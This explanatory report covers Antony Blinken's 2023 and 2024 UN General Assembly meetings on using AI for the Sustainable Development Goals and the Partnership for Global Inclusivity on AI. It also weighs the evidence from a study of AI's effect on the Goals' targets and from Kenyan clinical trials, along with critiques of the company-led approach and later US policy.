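# Antony Blinken's meetings on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals at the UN General Assembly, 2023 and 2024

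## What happened at the two meetings

Antony Blinken was US Secretary of State, the country's chief diplomat, from January 2021 to January 2025, under President Joe Biden. In September 2023 and September 2024, during the UN General Assembly in New York, he brought officials and leading AI companies together to promote the use of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. The Goals are 17 aims on poverty, health, education, climate and other issues. All 193 UN members adopted them in 2015, with a 2030 deadline. At the 2024 meeting, Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (the Partnership), an arrangement between the State Department and eight companies.

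By then, Blinken had worked with Congress to give the Department a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy and an office for a special envoy on emerging technology, as Fick (2023), the official in charge of both, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

In 2023 the Goals were at their halfway point and badly behind schedule. Each Goal is divided into narrower targets, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, reported on these that spring. Of the roughly 140 targets with usable data, about 12 per cent were on track, more than half were moderately or severely off track, and some 30 per cent had stalled or gone backwards, according to Princess Haya Bint Al Hussein's summary in a speech. Blinken also cited 12 per cent at the AI meeting, but as the share of Goals on track rather than targets, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *United States decries downturn in SDGs performance, advocates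 AI*. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, did the same at the Council on Foreign Relations and joked that the percentage "sounds better than saying one or two", since 12 per cent of the 17 Goals is about two.

Both of Blinken's AI meetings were side events at the General Assembly's high-level week, which brings heads of government and ministers to New York each September. Groups of members organise side events around the formal sessions and choose the subjects and guests. Governments and companies can announce money or programmes at these events, and the hosts can publish a statement of what the participants agreed on, but these conclusions are not binding. Blinken also could not commit US foreign assistance on his own, because Congress must appropriate all of it.

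### The New York Public Library, 18 September 2023

Seven governments convened the first meeting: Japan, Kenya, Morocco, Singapore, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The fullest account of it is the U.S. State Department's *Artificial Intelligence for Accelerating Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals* (2023). Blinken chaired the session, according to the British government's announcement, which Electronic Specifier carried.

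At the meeting, the British Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, set out a programme called AI for Development to build skills, innovation and computing power in Africa, according to Computer Weekly's *UK wants international collaboration on AI for development*. Japan's foreign minister, Yoko Kamikawa, could not attend, so a senior official, Akahori, spoke instead. According to a statement on the foreign ministry's website, Akahori described how Japanese power suppliers combine sensors, weather forecasts and AI to match supply with demand when wind and sunshine vary. Akahori also warned that a few might monopolise the benefits of AI because data, infrastructure and capital are unevenly spread.

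Ruchira Kamboj, India's ambassador to the UN, spoke at the meeting, though India had not convened it. At the time, India chaired the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy. In *Artificial Intelligence for Accelerating Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals*, Kamboj (2023) called AI "scarily powerful" and offered to share India's experience with emerging economies.

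Four speakers came from the UN system:

- Doreen Bogdan-Martin, Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology
- Natalia Kanem, Executive Director of the UN Population Fund
- Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology
- Alain Labrique, head of digital health at the World Health Organization

Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen spoke for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, where he was Deputy Secretary-General.

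Much of the programme consisted of demonstrations. Eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) showed uses of AI in health, education, food security, energy and climate. So did Carnegie Mellon University and two philanthropic organisations, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and Schmidt Futures.

Carnegie Mellon's dean of engineering, Bill Sanders, brought Choukouriyah Arinloye of Benin, a master's student from the university's campus in Kigali, Rwanda. Arinloye described a research project on whether AI can detect flood patterns in satellite images, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Dean Demonstrates How AI Could Advance SDGs at UN Briefing*. Such software typically learns from images in which people have marked the flooded ground, then marks flooding in new images. A relief agency could use the results to see where the water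 is before anyone reaches the area. Arinloye's project was a feasibility study, not a service that a government was already running.

In its statement the State Department set down seven points that participants "acknowledged". In shortened form:

- All parts of the world should benefit from AI.
- Discussion of how to apply AI to the Goals should be inclusive.
- Realising the benefits requires responsible governance of the technology.
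- Partnership between governments, companies and others, including civil society, offers the best chance of using AI responsibly for the Goals.
- Developers of powerful new AI should use it to help speed up progress on the Goals.
- Countries and AI companies should write aims related to the Goals into their strategies and plans.
- An inclusive future that respects rights needs supporting frameworks for education, public awareness and governance.

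Participants also recognised that AI could leave developing countries behind, deepen inequality and entrench bias. The two points about developers and strategies are the closest to instructions, but they include no date, amount or way of checking. The statement ended with a general commitment to keep working together and sharing information. Individual governments and companies made firmer promises. Blinken, for example, said he would work with Congress to seek $15 million in assistance.

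### The General Assembly resolution of March 2024

Six months later, the United States brought the General Assembly a resolution it had drafted on AI and sustainable development. The six countries that had convened the library meeting with it all co-sponsored the resolution.

On 14 March 2024, the United States and 54 other sponsors argued publicly for the resolution in the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the EU's diplomatic service. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, without a vote, on 21 March. By then China and 122 other countries had joined as co-sponsors, according to the German broadcaster DW. Thomas-Greenfield told delegates when she introduced the text that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the UN meeting record, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark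 Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers only non-military AI. In it, the Assembly asks states to help developing countries gain access to AI through funding, better internet connections, technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" and capacity-building, which means training people and strengthening institutions so that a country can develop, use and regulate AI itself. States should not use, or should stop using, AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. At home, they should develop their own rules for AI, encourage testing before release, give users ways to report faults and misuse, and promote labels or watermarks that help people recognise AI-generated content. The Assembly also asks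 them to share good practice on handling data and to promote AI that preserves linguistic diversity, starting with the languages in its training data.

The resolution is not binding. Its operative verbs are "encourages", "invites" and "calls upon", and the Assembly repeatedly left room for national priorities. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, describes the resolution as setting goals and principles without creating rules, starting work on a treaty or proposing a form of international AI governance. The G7, the OECD and UNESCO, among others, had already issued AI principles. The note concludes that the resolution tied AI more thoroughly to sustainable development than its predecessors did and received more support. By September 2024, Blinken could point to a text that every UN member had accepted.

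### Grand Central, 23 September 2024

The second meeting took place at Grand Central Station and lasted about an hour, going by the U.S. State Department (2024) video of it. Its title was "Advancing Sustainable Development through Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI". Blinken (2024), in *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development*, announced the Partnership and then gave the stage to its eight companies, whose speakers had about a minute each:

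| Company | Speaker |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Microsoft | Brad Smith, vice chair and president |
| IBM | Gary Cohn, vice chairman |
| Amazon | David Zapolsky |
| Google | James Manyika |
| Meta | Joelle Pineau |
| Nvidia | Ned Finkle, vice president of government affairs |
| Anthropic | Sarah Heck |

Most of them mixed new pledges with work already under way. Zapolsky talked about Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit that uses AI to help answer mothers' questions by text message and refers them for care when it spots a risk. Manyika, who had co-chaired the UN's advisory body on AI, talked about growing up in the Global South and described Google's work on undersea cables, translation and flood forecasting.

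Seven governments had convened the 2023 library meeting, but the United States was the only government in the Partnership. Inflection AI and the two philanthropies from 2023 were not members. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most large AI models run on, was the only new participant.

According to Blinken, the government and the companies together committed more than $100 million, with $33 million in US assistance announced at the same time. The Partnership apparently took the form of a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions and creates no legal duties. The U.S. State Department's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI* (2024), the fact sheet for the launch, describes such a memorandum as "signed today" in its entry on Google. It also sets out the Partnership's three aims, which Blinken called the three Cs: compute, capacity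 and context.

Compute is the processing power needed to train or run AI models. Few developers in poor countries own the specialised chips, so they rent computing time over the internet or pay a company each time they use its model. The Partnership was to make both cheaper, mainly through credits, which are prepaid allowances. Anthropic, for example, offered government teams access to its model Claude through an API, which lets one piece of software send requests to another. With API credits, a ministry could build Claude into its own service for citizens without paying for each request at first. Heck addressed such teams directly from the stage, including "a team of two people sitting in Uganda".

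To build capacity, Nvidia promised free training for developers and IT professionals in emerging economies. Nearly all the companies' capacity-building pledges were of this kind, offering courses, certificates or technical guidance. Help with regulating AI came mostly from US government programmes, such as a State Department project to develop an AI policy framework in member states of the Organization of American States.

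Context meant local datasets, including data on indigenous languages and cultures. AI models tend to make more mistakes about people and places missing from their training data. For example, a model that gives crop advice may be of little use in Malawi if it was trained mostly on data from American farms. Among the company pledges, the nearest example is IBM's work with NASA and the UN Development Programme to develop datasets for earth science and energy access and make them easier for developing countries to obtain. Meta announced a related project with UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and the AI company Hugging Face to offer translation in 200 languages. However, context had the weakest support of the three aims. IBM's data work was already going on, Meta's project supplied translation and not data, and no company's entry in the fact sheet contains a specific new pledge to build local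 datasets.

Sources differ on whether the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI had eight or nine member companies, but eight is better supported. Ruth Berry of Nvidia included Apple as a ninth member in a post on the company's blog on the day of the launch, *NVIDIA Partners for Globally Inclusive AI in US Government Initiative*. It is unclear why. The State Department's fact sheet does not list Apple, Apple had no speaker at Grand Central, and a later flyer inviting expressions of interest in the partnership by 31 January 2025 still gave the number as eight.

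### The three government documents

At the meeting, Blinken also released two documents, the AI in Global Development Playbook and the Global AI Research Agenda, and drew attention to a third from July, the Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights. All three are voluntary guidance.

The Playbook is for aid agencies, governments, foundations and companies that run or pay for development work. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the government's main aid agency, to publish such a guide. In January 2024 they asked the public for information to help them write it, in the Federal Register notice *AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024). ICTworks' *Introducing the United States AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024) reprinted the summary, in which the government said that 17 per cent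 of the Goals were on track. The recommendations cover eight areas. Skills, access to computing, and local datasets match the Partnership's aims almost exactly. The others are digital infrastructure, governance, transparency, climate, and evidence of what works. On evidence, the Playbook recommends testing AI rigorously in the places where people will use it and publishing the findings. It also includes case studies of existing projects.

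The Research Agenda is aimed at researchers and their funders. It identifies subjects that deserve more study, including how AI affects societies outside rich countries, how it will affect labour markets worldwide, and how to make AI systems safe. AIhub's *US Global AI Research Agenda report released* (2024) lists these alongside more practical advice on how funders, research centres and individual teams should conduct such work. One of the agenda's themes is research infrastructure that more countries can share.

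The U.S. State Department's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) adds human rights to each of the four functions in an existing voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. An organisation should set up policies and responsibilities ("govern"), work out where and on whom a system will be used ("map"), assess its effects ("measure"), and prevent or respond to problems ("manage"). The Department warns that image software that handles darker skin badly can introduce bias into whatever relies on it, and that a tool for tracking vehicles can be used for harassment. Under "govern", it recommends that organisations have a procedure for safely retiring a system when complaints show that it is affecting people's rights or safety unacceptably.

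## The case Blinken and his partners made

Blinken made his argument in stages, starting with a July 2023 article he wrote with Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary. A week earlier, President Biden had announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Most dealt with safety, but the companies also promised to develop AI for "society's greatest challenges". In *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, Blinken and Raimondo used the Goals as their example of such challenges. They wrote that AI could speed up work on clean water, poverty and public health, and that the question was "not whether to use it, but how". The library meeting two months later was subtitled "Addressing Society's Greatest Challenges".

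At the library, Blinken began by saying that progress seemed to have "plateaued" on half of the Goals and that the world was moving backward, according to The Guardian Nigeria. He concluded that governments should use every tool they had, including AI. Some were already using it to forecast extreme weather, raise farm yields and prepare for disease outbreaks.

By September 2024, Blinken was calling AI's promise "increasingly a present-day possibility". He cited chatbots that tutor students with disabilities in Brazil, software that manages renewable energy grids in Indonesia and apps that help Indian farmers adapt to a changing climate. But he said AI was leaving people behind because they lacked access to it or the capacity to use it. The Partnership's three aims of compute, capacity and context followed from this diagnosis.

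Blinken gave two reasons why Americans should care about wider access to AI. First, rising temperatures, viruses and hunger have effects across borders, so a tool that works in more countries also protects the United States. Second, wider access would lead to more useful inventions, since no country has a monopoly on good ideas and "somewhere someone has at least the beginnings of an answer" to almost any problem. He argued that making AI more inclusive served the national interest and the interests of American firms and investors, and was "not an act of generosity".

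Fick had made this argument more forcefully to the Senate in November 2023. He testified that the government's $15 million had drawn in far more money from companies, and that when the United States pulls back, "our adversaries and competitors fill the void". Blinken did not name any rival at Grand Central.

The last step was to bring in the companies. They own the models, chips and data centres, so the State Department could not widen access on its own. Blinken called public-private partnerships "part of the secret sauce of success".

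Blinken and his partners were clearly right that the Goals are behind schedule and that access to AI is uneven. It is less certain that AI would greatly speed up progress toward the Goals, or that poor access is the main thing preventing it from doing so.

### Where safety came in

Blinken said that governance, meaning international rules and norms for safe and trustworthy systems, was "the foundation for making AI more inclusive". He didn't explain the connection at length, but presumably people will not adopt a technology they distrust, and an unsafe system could hurt the people it was supposed to help.

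He cited several measures as progress. Under the voluntary commitments, companies would test the security of new products before release and develop tools to help users recognise AI-generated content. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had turned similar promises into a code of conduct for developers. The General Assembly had adopted its March resolution. In November 2024, the United States would host the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

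None of these measures was binding, and the Partnership added little to them. In its fact sheet, the U.S. State Department wrote of an "unwavering commitment to safety", but none of the eight companies' entries includes a new pledge to test models for safety.

The dangers that Blinken and his co-hosts named depended a good deal on the occasion. On 19 December 2024, a month before leaving office, Blinken chaired a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI, and the risks he described there were quite different from those he had described at Grand Central:

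| Occasion | Risks named |
|---|---|
| Article with Raimondo, July 2023 | False information, discrimination, repression, help with making a bioweapon, cyber attacks |
| Hosts' statement on the library meeting, September 2023 | Developing countries left behind, inequality, bias, disruption of societies |
| Blinken's speech at Grand Central, September 2024 | People left behind, wider inequality within and between countries |
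| Blinken's speech to the Security Council, December 2024 | Cyber attacks, surveillance of journalists and dissidents, malfunctioning weapons, manipulation of public opinion |

The hosts' 2023 statement and Blinken's 2024 speech did not mention bioweapons, cyber attacks or the possibility that people could lose control of very capable AI, though Akahori did warn at the library of disinformation and more sophisticated digital crime. The meetings' focus on development may explain these omissions, but when the General Assembly adopted the March resolution, which was also largely about development, Harris (2024) referred to "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*.

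At the Security Council, Blinken also called for enforcement, which he had not done at Grand Central. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the Council's members should help to "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI".

The two sets of risks are hard to separate in practice. A model that sorts citizens' letters for a ministry could also sort intercepted messages for a security service. Anthropic offered free access only to government projects on public services, democracy and the Goals. Otherwise, the main safeguard was the Department's voluntary guidance on human rights.

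### What the companies and other governments argued

All eight companies agreed that more people should have access to AI, but they had different ideas about how to provide it.

Meta argued for open models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers. Joelle Pineau said at Grand Central that openness was crucial for "democratizing access" and would increase trust. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Security Council in December that many governments would find it unacceptable for a handful of companies to control their citizens' "digital diet", so the basic models must be free and open. He proposed that data centres around the world train a shared model on cultural material in every language. He also said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence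 in Conflicts*.

Anthropic and OpenAI instead offered API access, which keeps the model on the company's servers, so users do not need powerful computers of their own. The company can watch for misuse and cut off abusers, but it can also raise its prices or withdraw the model. Anthropic's offer was for government teams, while Sam Altman aimed OpenAI's at developers and organisations in low- and middle-income countries.

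Microsoft saw infrastructure as the main gap. Brad Smith said that 700 million people still had no electricity, 142 years after one of the first power plants opened in lower Manhattan. He said AI should reach everyone within a decade, and that Microsoft would build data centres in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. Nvidia emphasised its support for start-ups and universities. Each company's solution suited its own business, which is a reason to be careful with their accounts of what poor countries lack most, though it does not make any of them wrong.

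At the 2023 meeting, Akahori argued that AI could ease conflicts between Goals, such as the one between cutting emissions and keeping the power supply steady. He also wanted countries to build the values of the Goals into rules for AI, and pointed to the G7 talks on such rules, which Japan was leading.

Kamboj presented India as an AI power, with the world's largest pool of skilled AI professionals and a policy of "AI for All". Her examples included education, healthcare and an anti-drone defence system. She also called for clear regulation in sensitive sectors such as health and finance, and for investment in safety research.

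The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, was already negotiating a binding treaty on AI. Pejčinović Burić (2023), in *UNGA78 Side Event*, devoted most of her short speech to it. She said the treaty would rest on existing standards of human rights and the rule of law, and that countries outside Europe were welcome to join. The United States took part in the negotiations and signed the treaty in September 2024. Blinken did not mention it in his speech at Grand Central that month, but he cited it at the Security Council in December.

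### The 80 per cent figure

As his main evidence that AI could help the Goals, Blinken said at the library that experts estimated it could advance "nearly 80 per cent of the SDGs and their targets". He repeated the figure to the Security Council without naming a source.

The figure almost certainly comes from Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020), in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*. They found evidence that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets, or 79 per cent, and some potential for it to help with all 17 Goals. The figure is a share of the targets, not of the Goals. Google also gives 134 targets and 79 per cent in a research brief on AI and the Goals, but credits the numbers to the UN's economic and social department and puts the total number of targets at 179.

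The ten researchers, who came from engineering and the natural and social sciences, acted as the expert panel themselves. For each target, they looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder it. One or more of them searched the literature on a Goal, a colleague who had not taken part in the search challenged the results, and the researchers discussed the findings until they agreed. One published study was enough to count a target, although they found several for most targets. They accepted laboratory work and reports from official bodies as well as studies of AI in real use.

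Using the same method, the researchers found that AI could hinder 59 targets, or 35 per cent. Blinken did not mention this finding in the speeches where he used the 80 per cent figure. The 134 targets that AI could help and the 59 it could hinder add up to 193, so at least 24 of the 169 targets must be in both groups. One of these is ending extreme poverty. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, but it may also raise the qualifications people need for a job. The researchers also warned that large computing centres use a lot of energy, which could work against the Goals on clean energy and climate. This warning is relevant to Microsoft's plans for data centres.

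The researchers then weighted the evidence by quality. Studies with strong data and wide application counted in full, and pure speculation counted for a quarter. The share of targets that AI could help fell from 79 to 71 per cent, and the share it could hinder fell from 35 to 23 per cent. The larger fall in the second figure may mean that the fears were less well founded than the hopes, but the researchers pointed out that people who work on AI have an interest in publishing good news, and that harms can take longer to detect.

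Even the weighted figure does not measure how much AI would help. A target counts the same whether AI might bring it slightly closer or achieve it outright, and many of the studies took place in laboratories or used small datasets. The count also depends on which papers the team found and how it read them. In the 2019 preprint, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, the totals were 128 and 58. The final version came out almost three years before ChatGPT, so it could not cover the language models that most of Blinken's partners were offering.

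The study does support another part of Blinken's case. Vinuesa and colleagues found few examples of AI applied to the Goals in countries without strong AI research. They urged funders to support tools designed for local problems, which is close to what Blinken meant by context.

Tedesco (2025) observes in *Bridging the Gap* that the use of AI has grown exponentially since 2015, while progress on most targets has stopped or reversed. AI may not have caused any of this, as the same years included a pandemic, but its spread has not been enough to get the Goals back on track.

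### Evidence from Kenya

To find out whether AI helps, researchers have to compare people who have it with similar people who do not. David Zapolsky of Amazon came closest to offering such evidence at Grand Central. He said that Jacaranda Health, the Kenyan text-message service, reached 1.5 million mothers, who were more likely to attend prenatal visits and twice as likely to use family planning services. He did not say whom they were compared with. Mothers who sign up for a health service may already be more inclined to seek care, and some of the benefit could come from the text messages rather than the AI.

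Researchers have studied another Kenyan tool more rigorously. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. Its AI Consult software uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to check each part of a patient's record in the background once the clinician finishes it. A green light means no concerns, and a yellow light offers optional advice. The clinician must read a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

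Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told a reporter that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in a baby. "That child would have just gone home," she said (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. The team came from Penda and OpenAI, but independent doctors judged the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients. This difference could be due to chance.

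A later trial measured patient outcomes directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and an expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

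Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult made patients better, though the tool could have a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect. The researchers estimated that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to measure an effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

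In a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered 92 per cent of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of them. The tool made no clear difference to how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever.

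Both studies took place in one private, urban network that already audited its care closely. AI might help more in clinics with lower standards, or less in clinics without reliable electronic records. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4o.

In the Penda studies, getting clinicians to use the model well was harder than providing access, which Blinken saw as the obstacle. The model cost about four cents per patient in the trial. Clinicians had to request feedback from an earlier version and did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then redesigned the software to run automatically and coached its staff, and the effect on errors grew. It could do this because it had used electronic records since 2017 and had its own technical and quality teams. API credits alone would probably achieve little for a clinic without those resources.

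## Objections and competing approaches

### Credits, training and dependence

Penda's clinics could make good use of an American model because they already had electronic records and their own technical staff. Some critics of programmes like Blinken's think foreign help should go toward building that kind of local capacity. They think free credits and courses from US companies mainly bring those companies new customers.

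A year after Blinken left office, Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI policy, made this argument at length in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (2026). She said that partnerships should put first the "technological sovereignty" of countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, which she calls the Global Majority, meaning their ability to make their own choices about AI. This includes training, but also data centres open to local researchers, support for local AI firms, and auditors and regulators who understand both the technology and the local law. In her view, companies' programmes cannot replace steady public funding because they follow "business imperatives, like market access and entry". A company can pull out when its strategy, its profits or the trade rules change.

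Okolo lists the Partnership among the American programmes whose decline she regrets, and her argument was not directed at it. But the terms of the companies' offers give her argument some support. Amazon's credits paid for Amazon's own cloud services. Nvidia's programme for start-ups included hardware discounts and help bringing products to market, and Meta offered developers who used its models advertising credits as well as grants, according to the U.S. State Department. A start-up that builds its product with this help has good reason to stay as a paying customer. That reason is probably strongest with cloud credits, since moving a whole system to another provider is usually harder than switching language models.

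The best reply is that free access helps people now, while local infrastructure takes years. In Okolo's own example, Microsoft planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya that was supposed to open in May 2026, but construction had not begun when she wrote that January. A ministry can start using API credits the day it receives them. Okolo accepts that data centres are slow to build, and suggests that the US government require American companies to export more small, high-quality open models, which local researchers could adapt. This would be quicker and would leave the users in control, though small models cannot do everything that the largest ones can. Okolo also reports that African researchers are turning to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, because they cost less than American ones.

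Okolo concedes that most of these countries are far from being able to make their own chips. They therefore cannot be fully independent, and the practical question is who owns what they build with imported chips. She praises a $90 million investment in Cassava Technologies, an African company that now uses Nvidia's technology. The US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency, made the investment with Google and the Finnish investor Finnfund in December 2024. Blinken was still in office then, so the US government was backing local ownership as well as company credits.

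The weak point in Okolo's case is its reliance on steady public funding. She contrasts the $15 million and $33 million that the United States announced in 2023 and 2024 with the European Union's Africa Initiative, which has €500.5 million for joint research between African and European institutions. Yet many of the US programmes she describes stopped or stalled after the change of government in 2025, while companies kept selling and training. Okolo argues that the United States should create funding that survives elections. She does not explain how, and it would be difficult because Congress can revise foreign assistance every year.

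### Working through the UN

A second group of critics wanted the UN, rather than one government and eight companies, to organise the help. In the same week as the Grand Central meeting, China and Zambia held their own high-level meeting in New York on AI capacity-building. In *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, Mohammed told attendees that AI capacity was concentrated in "a handful of powerful companies – and even fewer countries". Like Blinken, she cited the figure of nearly 80 per cent, but she concluded that countries should pool expertise and training data in shared networks for anyone who needed them.

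China had already put this approach to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, according to Okolo. That was more than the American resolution had attracted in March. China followed up with a capacity-building plan for developing countries and a Group of Friends that meets regularly, and people from more than 40 countries have attended its workshops in Beijing and Shanghai. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and has also announced AI projects for farming in Kenya and Nigeria.

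China's own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*), far fewer than the 140 countries that co-sponsored the 2024 resolution. Supporting a resolution has few consequences for a government, whereas joining a new organisation led by China may complicate its relations with Washington.

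The UN's own proposals came from the advisory body on AI that Manyika had co-chaired. In its final report, published just before Blinken's 2024 meeting, the body recommended a network of AI centres to share expertise and training data, a common framework for data, and a Global Fund on AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. The fund would pay for much the same things as the Partnership, but countries could get help without depending on one company's offer or on American foreign policy.

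The UN has so far made more progress with advice than with money. A scientific panel of 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026, according to Mills. A 2025 United Nations report reviewed voluntary ways of financing AI capacity-building, but in February 2026 Guterres was still calling for governments to establish the fund, as UN India records. He set a target of $3 billion, about thirty times what Blinken announced for the Partnership, and called it "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). It is unclear whether any government or company has paid in since. In July, at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, he warned again that AI could widen inequality unless countries cooperated, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports.

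This delay is the main argument for Blinken's approach. He did not need 193 governments to agree, and the companies could hand out credits as soon as they chose to. A UN fund would probably also have to buy much of its computing from the same few firms. China's help can create dependence too. Okolo worries that AI infrastructure may come with a model of government in which ministries control the data and nobody independent can check how they use it. But she also explains that many governments like dealing with China because it offers predictable funding and does not interfere in how they run their countries. Malaysia, for example, has said it wants to work with both powers.

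### The Trump administration's position

President Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and rejected the basis of Blinken's meetings. That March, a US diplomat told the General Assembly that the United States rejected the Goals and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course. The administration argued that the Goals were a soft form of world government that conflicted with US sovereignty and the rights and interests of Americans, and said that voters had turned against such projects. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States also rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

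Trump repeated this at the General Assembly in September 2026. He dismissed efforts to put AI under international control as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." In the same debate, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that every region should have its own computing power and language models and be able to inspect the systems it uses.

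The Trump administration wants other countries to use American AI, but as customers. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more exports to allies and partners, and Trump ordered an export programme the same month. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's summary, explains that companies must offer a "full-stack" package of chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security, and services such as cloud storage, so a foreign government could buy a complete system. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, which runs the programme, wants the world's next AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values".

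Groups of companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department picked the first 33 groups. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, US commercial diplomats will present the groups' packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", and the government will review their export licences faster and give them priority when they seek federal financing. (The administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence", hence "SI".) Salesforce's package runs on the company's own cloud. A second phase, due to open on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering the full stack.

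This approach has merit. A company that expects to be paid has a reason to keep a system working, whereas a free trial can end quietly once the publicity is over. Federal financing could also support much larger projects than a few million dollars in credits can. And Blinken said in 2024 that wider access was in the interests of American firms, so the new programme departs more from his development aims than from his commercial ones.

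The countries furthest behind on the Goals can afford the least. Okolo adds that exports alone do not train researchers or regulators, and that the United States is asking others to adopt its models of governance when it has no comprehensive AI law of its own. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) criticised the programme on its own terms, fearing it would approve deals that companies would have made anyway. They urged the administration to use it as a tool of economic statecraft.

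US policy still includes training. Signatories of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact*, a voluntary pledge linked to the G20 group of large economies, promise to invest in preparing workers for AI. The compact sets no amounts and does not mention the Goals.

In January 2025, four months after promising wider access to compute at Grand Central, the Biden administration issued an export control, the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the countries Okolo writes about. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before it was enforced, but introduced a narrower rule in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will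 pass them on to others. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they file reports. An Indonesian firm building a data centre in Jakarta therefore needs a licence for its chips, while an American competitor there may not. The best evidence yet for Okolo's warning about dependence comes from this security policy rather than from any company's business plan.

### The complaint about disinformation

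Free-speech campaigners objected to the 2024 package's funding for AI that identifies disinformation. Someone has to decide which statements are false, and a government that pays for the work may favour the answers that suit it. Software can sort millions of posts without a person reading them, so a design mistake could affect many people who said nothing untrue. Someone in another country whose posts disappear because of an American grant would have little chance of challenging it in an American court.

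The U.S. State Department planned to spend "over $3 million", roughly a tenth of the $33 million in planned US assistance, on programmes that use AI to identify misinformation and disinformation and to keep online hate from leading to violence against religious minorities. Programmes on democracy, human and labour rights, and justice were to get about four times as much. None of the eight companies' pledges mentioned disinformation.

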